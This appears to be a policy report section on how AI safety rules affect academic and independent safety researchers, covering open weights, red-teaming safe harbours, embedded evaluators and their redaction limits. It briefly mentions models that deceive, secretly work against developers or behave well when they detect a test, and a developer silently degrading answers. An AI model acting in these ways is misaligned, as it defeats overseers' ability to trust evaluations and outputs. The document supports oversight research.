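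A trigger based on AI spending would protect academics well. A threshold of $1 billion a year, for example, would be about 67 times the median computing research budget in Allen and Taufer's better-funded states. A spending trigger would also avoid treating a university with large hospitals more strictly than a well-funded start-up, as California's revenue threshold could. Adapting a powerful open-weight model would not make an academic a regulated developer.

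Regulating developers rather than individual models would also change the type of cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to look at a developer's procedures as a whole, such as how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by employees. Most of that is a fixed cost per company, so a developer with ten models would pay little more than a developer with one. That favours the largest covered companies over the smallest, but companies below the trigger would pay nothing. If the government supervised companies continuously instead of approving each model, newcomers would also not use up their money during a six-month wait for approval.

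Like California's revenue threshold, a spending trigger could miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want entity-based rules to be the only ones, so a government could keep a narrow test for particularly dangerous abilities that applies to every developer. But this test would bring back part of the difficulty with the precursor traits, because Ball and Ramakrishnan say experts still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them.

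## Access to models for academic and independent safety researchers

A rule that applied only to companies with very large AI budgets would exempt nearly every academic and independent safety researcher, but it wouldn't guarantee them access to models. Most of them study existing models, either by prompting those that companies host or by downloading open-weight models and experimenting on them. Safety rules would therefore affect these researchers mainly by changing what developers let outsiders use.

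### What researchers do with open weights

Someone using a company's chatbot can ask it questions and read the answers, but someone with the model's weights can also retrain it, remove its safeguards, or trace which parts of it are active when it gives a false answer. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), from the think tank CSET, compared more than 250 publications that needed access to weights with more than 130 that used closed models. CSET reports that researchers in the second group did almost nothing except prompt the models. It chose the first group because those papers used weights, so the comparison shows what weights are useful for but not how many researchers depend on them.

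*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models from papers at a leading machine learning conference, mostly from 2025. Most of the findings came from comparing measurements, for example across models of different sizes. Researchers mostly used open models when they altered something inside a model to see what would change, or when they described its behaviour closely. Altering the model is usually the better way to find out why it behaves as it does.

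*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), the widest count, covers all of science and found about 157,000 papers since 2023 that used language models for research. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the papers that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one. Among papers that used two or more families, which are more often about AI itself, 87% included at least one open-weight family.

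None of these counts covers safety research alone. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that companies should have to release small open models, mentions more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used versions of Meta's LLaMA to develop attacks, defences or ways to interpret models. These studies show that open weights matter to safety research, but not what share of that research uses them.

Having the weights doesn't help much without the hardware to run them. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) examined 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. In 2019 and 2020, publicly released models were 2.7 times as large as the ones researchers studied, and by 2024 they were 10.3 times as large. Part of the access problem therefore comes from a lack of hardware, not from rules or companies' secrecy.

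### Who publishes safety research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 papers from universities and 255 from companies on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. These made up 20% of the companies' generative AI papers and 14% of the universities'. The paper gives no separate figure for non-profits such as METR or Redwood Research.

Companies probably do more safety research than their 37% share of these papers suggests. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 safety papers from three leading companies, but warned that the companies may leave a significant amount of research unpublished, partly because publishing it could help competitors.

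If a loss of access stopped half of the university papers and nothing replaced them, the companies' share would rise from 37% to 54%. The mix of subjects would also change, because companies publish mostly on testing models and on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). They have given little attention to policy or to risks that appear after a model is in use.

### When developers restrict their own models

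A liability rule, or just the fear of a scandal, gives a developer a reason to stop people from provoking its model into dangerous behaviour, which safety researchers do deliberately to test it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without a warning, a reason or a chance to appeal.

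An account suspension can end more than one project, because a researcher may need the same account for all their other work. Longpre and colleagues write that some researchers wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, and that others choose milder tests than they think the risk warrants. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues, which describe the problem well but can't show how many studies it has prevented.

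Developers can also hold back a whole model. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability, though no law required it to do so. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence found that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear.

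An academic who wanted to study whether the model deceives people had no obvious claim to a place in a programme for securing software. The wait was short, however, because in June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so anyone testing Fable 5 on those requests was partly testing the weaker model. This is a bigger problem for researchers than for customers.

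In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski writes that an Anthropic policy could silently make answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system, and that Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Academics often train a small model on a larger one's answers, which could look much like a competitor's work. A silent restriction is worse for them than a refusal, because they might publish the degraded answers as a finding about the model.

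### The proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises, one of which is a legal safe harbour. A company offering it agrees not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its policy for reporting flaws. This has a precedent in computer security, where the US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith researchers.

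The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. A company can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks for bomb-making instructions from someone who wants to make a bomb. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that companies let universities or non-profits vouch for accounts, or at least explain each suspension and hear appeals. Outside vouching would also make it harder for a company to favour researchers it likes. Some researchers had the impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its access programmes.

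The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to an adopted version. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test a model and publish the results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting users' data. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

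OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. The promise goes beyond what Longpre and colleagues asked for by including versions of a model that the public can't use, but unlike their proposal, it protects only evaluators whom the developer has accepted. A doctoral student who finds a flaw using an ordinary account would still have to rely on the company's goodwill.

### Security rules and outsiders

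The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them from theft. California also requires second-tier developers to describe their security practices. The easiest way to protect a model's weights is to give fewer people access to them, and outsiders are the easiest to exclude.

Outside evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that someone stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit for public models. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR found no sign that they obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A developer considering whether to share an unreleased model with a university department would have reason to ask how much the department spends on security.

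A company can reduce the risk by bringing researchers to the model. When the non-profit Transluce agreed to examine OpenAI's safety tests in November 2026, OpenAI required Transluce's staff to get its approval first and to work at OpenAI on the company's devices. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the company can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A small group can lose its only suitable researcher to such screening, as it can to the FBI checks on people who work with dangerous pathogens. The requirement to work on site may also exclude a professor who teaches in another city.

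Secrecy also limits what researchers can tell others afterwards. A detail of how a company trains its models may help outsiders judge whether the method is safe, but it may also help a rival train a better model. No security rule can allow the first use while preventing the second, so the company's commercial interest in secrecy and the public's interest in preventing theft will often lead to the same restriction.

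### Limits on open-weight models

The basic argument for limiting open weights is that developers can't recall them or make people who have copies install a safety update, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes. Users can also remove safeguards by retraining the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore recommends testing what an open model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it to cause harm. It also lists benefits of open models, including that they are easier for researchers to study.

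*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open models consistently 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a law stopped all new releases of capable open models, then after two years academics would be working on models that were 30 to 36 months behind. They could still do useful work on how language models function in general, but they could not study any dangerous behaviour that had appeared in the meantime.

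A limit in only one country would have a more complicated effect, because Chinese companies now make many of the most popular open models. Alibaba's Qwen model family accounts for half of the open-weight choices in Dunivin's single-family papers from 2026. But in papers with no visible link to China, researchers used other open models about twice as often as Chinese ones (18.5% against 9.2%). If a US law stopped American companies from releasing weights, Western researchers would lose more of what they use than researchers in China would. Many Western researchers could switch to Qwen, unless the law also restricted possession, as the Sanders–Casar bill would for models with any of the bill's precursor traits.

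*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness to keep some research material available, with each model's tier based on how safe its developer can show it to be. This would not restrict most current open models, but the ones it did restrict would be those whose dangers most need study, so it works best if vetted researchers can still get them.

*Position* would instead require frontier developers to release small "analog" versions of their models. It cites the research that followed LLaMA's release as a natural experiment, and says that some of the resulting safety tools later worked on closed models. But LLaMA was Meta's own main model family, not a small copy of a secret one. It is still unknown whether a small copy would show the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that people worry about in the large model. The proposal is cheap, though, and a typical academic can use a model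 that fits on four GPUs.

### What rules ask of outside evaluators

Rules that make developers cautious can also require them to give outsiders access. Under the EU code, developers of models with systemic risk must have qualified independent evaluators assess a new model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator responds to a public search. Illinois requires large developers to undergo audits.

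Outside testing began before any of these rules. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that outside testers checked GPT-5 for deception, hacking ability and the ability to act for long periods without help. Until recently, such tests usually happened shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring, which testers can't see from outside.

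In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They made these promises after the hack, and no law required them to. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) cites Anthropic's own commitment and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. The table shows the main agreements of October and November.

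| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risks, with access similar to its own risk teams' | Anthropic can redact information in agreed categories and decides what falls into them |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during its largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | As above; what staff say in conversation needs OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence |
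| Transluce | OpenAI | How well internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | As above; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |

Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results, and it can also teach the model to cheat.

Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools and can't veto their findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce gets six weeks of access, which it says is not comparable to an employee's.

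### How much the evaluators can tell the public

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It also says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because the details could speed up other developers.

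METR could state its main conclusions about risk and say that redactions had affected the evidence. Apollo Research and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI, and Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. These rights matter a lot because they let readers know that something is missing, but they don't let other researchers check the conclusions.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models may be the most serious restriction in the table. Apollo Research argues that the worst problems can arise in models that no customer has used yet. Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with influence over the company will see them, but the public and other researchers won't.

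Critics also object to how little contact the evaluators have with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

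Evaluators have still been willing to disagree with the companies. METR (2026) reviewed part of a February report in which Anthropic called the risk of a catastrophe from automated research very low. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but said the report itself didn't support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR did the review from outside the company and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

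Ajeya Cotra raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Accountants can check a company's books against agreed standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers can develop such methods only if they can see and argue about the evidence. If only a few evaluators see it and everyone else gets their verdicts, the science may advance slowly even if the verdicts are good. Inside access is therefore a poor substitute for open research, although it can reveal things that open research can't.

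### Whether a few organisations get the work

The same organizations keep appearing among the outside testers. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as independent testers of its o3 model, alongside the US and UK governments' institutes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By November 2026, METR had agreements to work inside two of those companies.

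New organisations can still enter the market, though. Transluce and Goodfire weren't on OpenAI's 2025 list. Anthropic is also working with the biological risk specialist SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. Accenture's involvement suggests that compulsory audits could create as much work for large consultancies as for research groups, since consultancies already have the lawyers, insurance and security staff.

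A new evaluator would first need money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though the companies supply computing. Working unpaid protects the evaluators' independence, but it means that demand for outside evaluation brings them work without income. Commercial ethics boards, by contrast, grew on fees from the drug companies whose trials they reviewed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the effort behind METR's assessment as about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Apollo Research's team of six for four months amounts to two person-years. If a person-year costs $300,000, a group working unpaid would have to raise about $160,000 from donors to do work on METR's scale, or $600,000 on Apollo's. The larger sum is a tenth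 of the median annual computing research budget in Allen and Taufer's lower-funded states.

It would also need staff with the right experience, which is easiest to get at an existing evaluator or an AI company. Anthropic asks for expertise in how evaluations of frontier models go wrong, including when a model behaves well because it detects the test. Evaluators must not own shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that testing a complete AI agent, including the software around the model, is still expensive.

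Independence is difficult to judge in such a small field. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few people, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR itself had disclosed. More evaluators would help, since a company would find it harder to ignore several groups that reached the same conclusion, and a government could assign an evaluator whose staff had no friends at the company.

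If developers accepted a standard contract in advance, a new organisation could start more easily because it wouldn't have to negotiate access, redaction and publication from scratch. Published criteria similarly helped later makers of heart devices. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

### What the remedies cost and whom they reach

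A safe harbour is the least burdensome option for companies. A company would have to write a policy, hear appeals and accept that a few bad actors will pose as researchers. The safe harbour would cover anyone who can open an account, including people without a university or funder. It wouldn't give them access to weights, internal documents or unreleased models.

Access programmes, in which a developer gives researchers free use of its models, are also fairly cheap. Giving 1,000 researchers $10,000 worth of use each would total $10 million at list prices, and would cost the developer less than that. Choosing the researchers is harder. If the company decides, it may favour people it knows or expects to be friendly, and may not reply to the others. Having universities and non-profits choose would fix much of this.

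Public computing helps a different group, researchers who already have open weights but can't run or retrain large models. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, giving 1,000 research groups four H100s each for a year would cost about $70 million. That is 0.14% of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026, but a large sum for a state planning something like CalCompute. The money would be much less useful if a law had cut off new open models, because researchers would have few recent models to run.

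NDIF, the service described in *NNsight and NDIF*, lets researchers share the hardware needed to run experiments on the internals of large open models, so they don't each need a machine big enough to hold them. A developer could in principle offer a similar service for a closed model, letting outsiders examine its internals without being able to copy the weights. The developer would have to limit the experiments carefully, since someone who can measure a model in enough detail may be able to reconstruct parts of it.

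For the most sensitive work, a government could pay for a secure testing centre that many research groups take turns using. Guards, vetted staff and protected computers would then be a single set of fixed costs instead of one for every university. Researchers would have to travel there and get clearance, so the centre would suit a six-week project better than a doctoral student's daily work. Developers would also have to hand over their models, which they have so far preferred to keep on their own premises.

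Konwinski's proposal, the most ambitious, is a research commons with enough computing power, staff and money for academics to work at the frontier without joining a company. Konwinski says training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, so the commons couldn't match the largest companies, and Konwinski doesn't expect it to. The commons would produce models that researchers can examine at every stage of training, which no access programme offers. But it would itself be a frontier developer, so every rule on frontier models would apply to it unless legislators exempted it.

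A levy on developers could pay for any of these, much as Italy funded independent drug trials with a charge on companies' promotional budgets. A 0.1% charge on $50 billion of computing spending would raise $50 million a year, more than three times the median computing research budget in Allen and Taufer's better-funded states. If a public body independent of the companies awarded the grants, evaluators could earn a living without taking money from the developers they examine. New organisations could apply, not just METR and Apollo Research.

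A grant alone wouldn't give a researcher access to a developer's models. A levy would work best alongside a legal right of access for qualified evaluators, with the regulator settling disputes about who qualifies and what a company may redact. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
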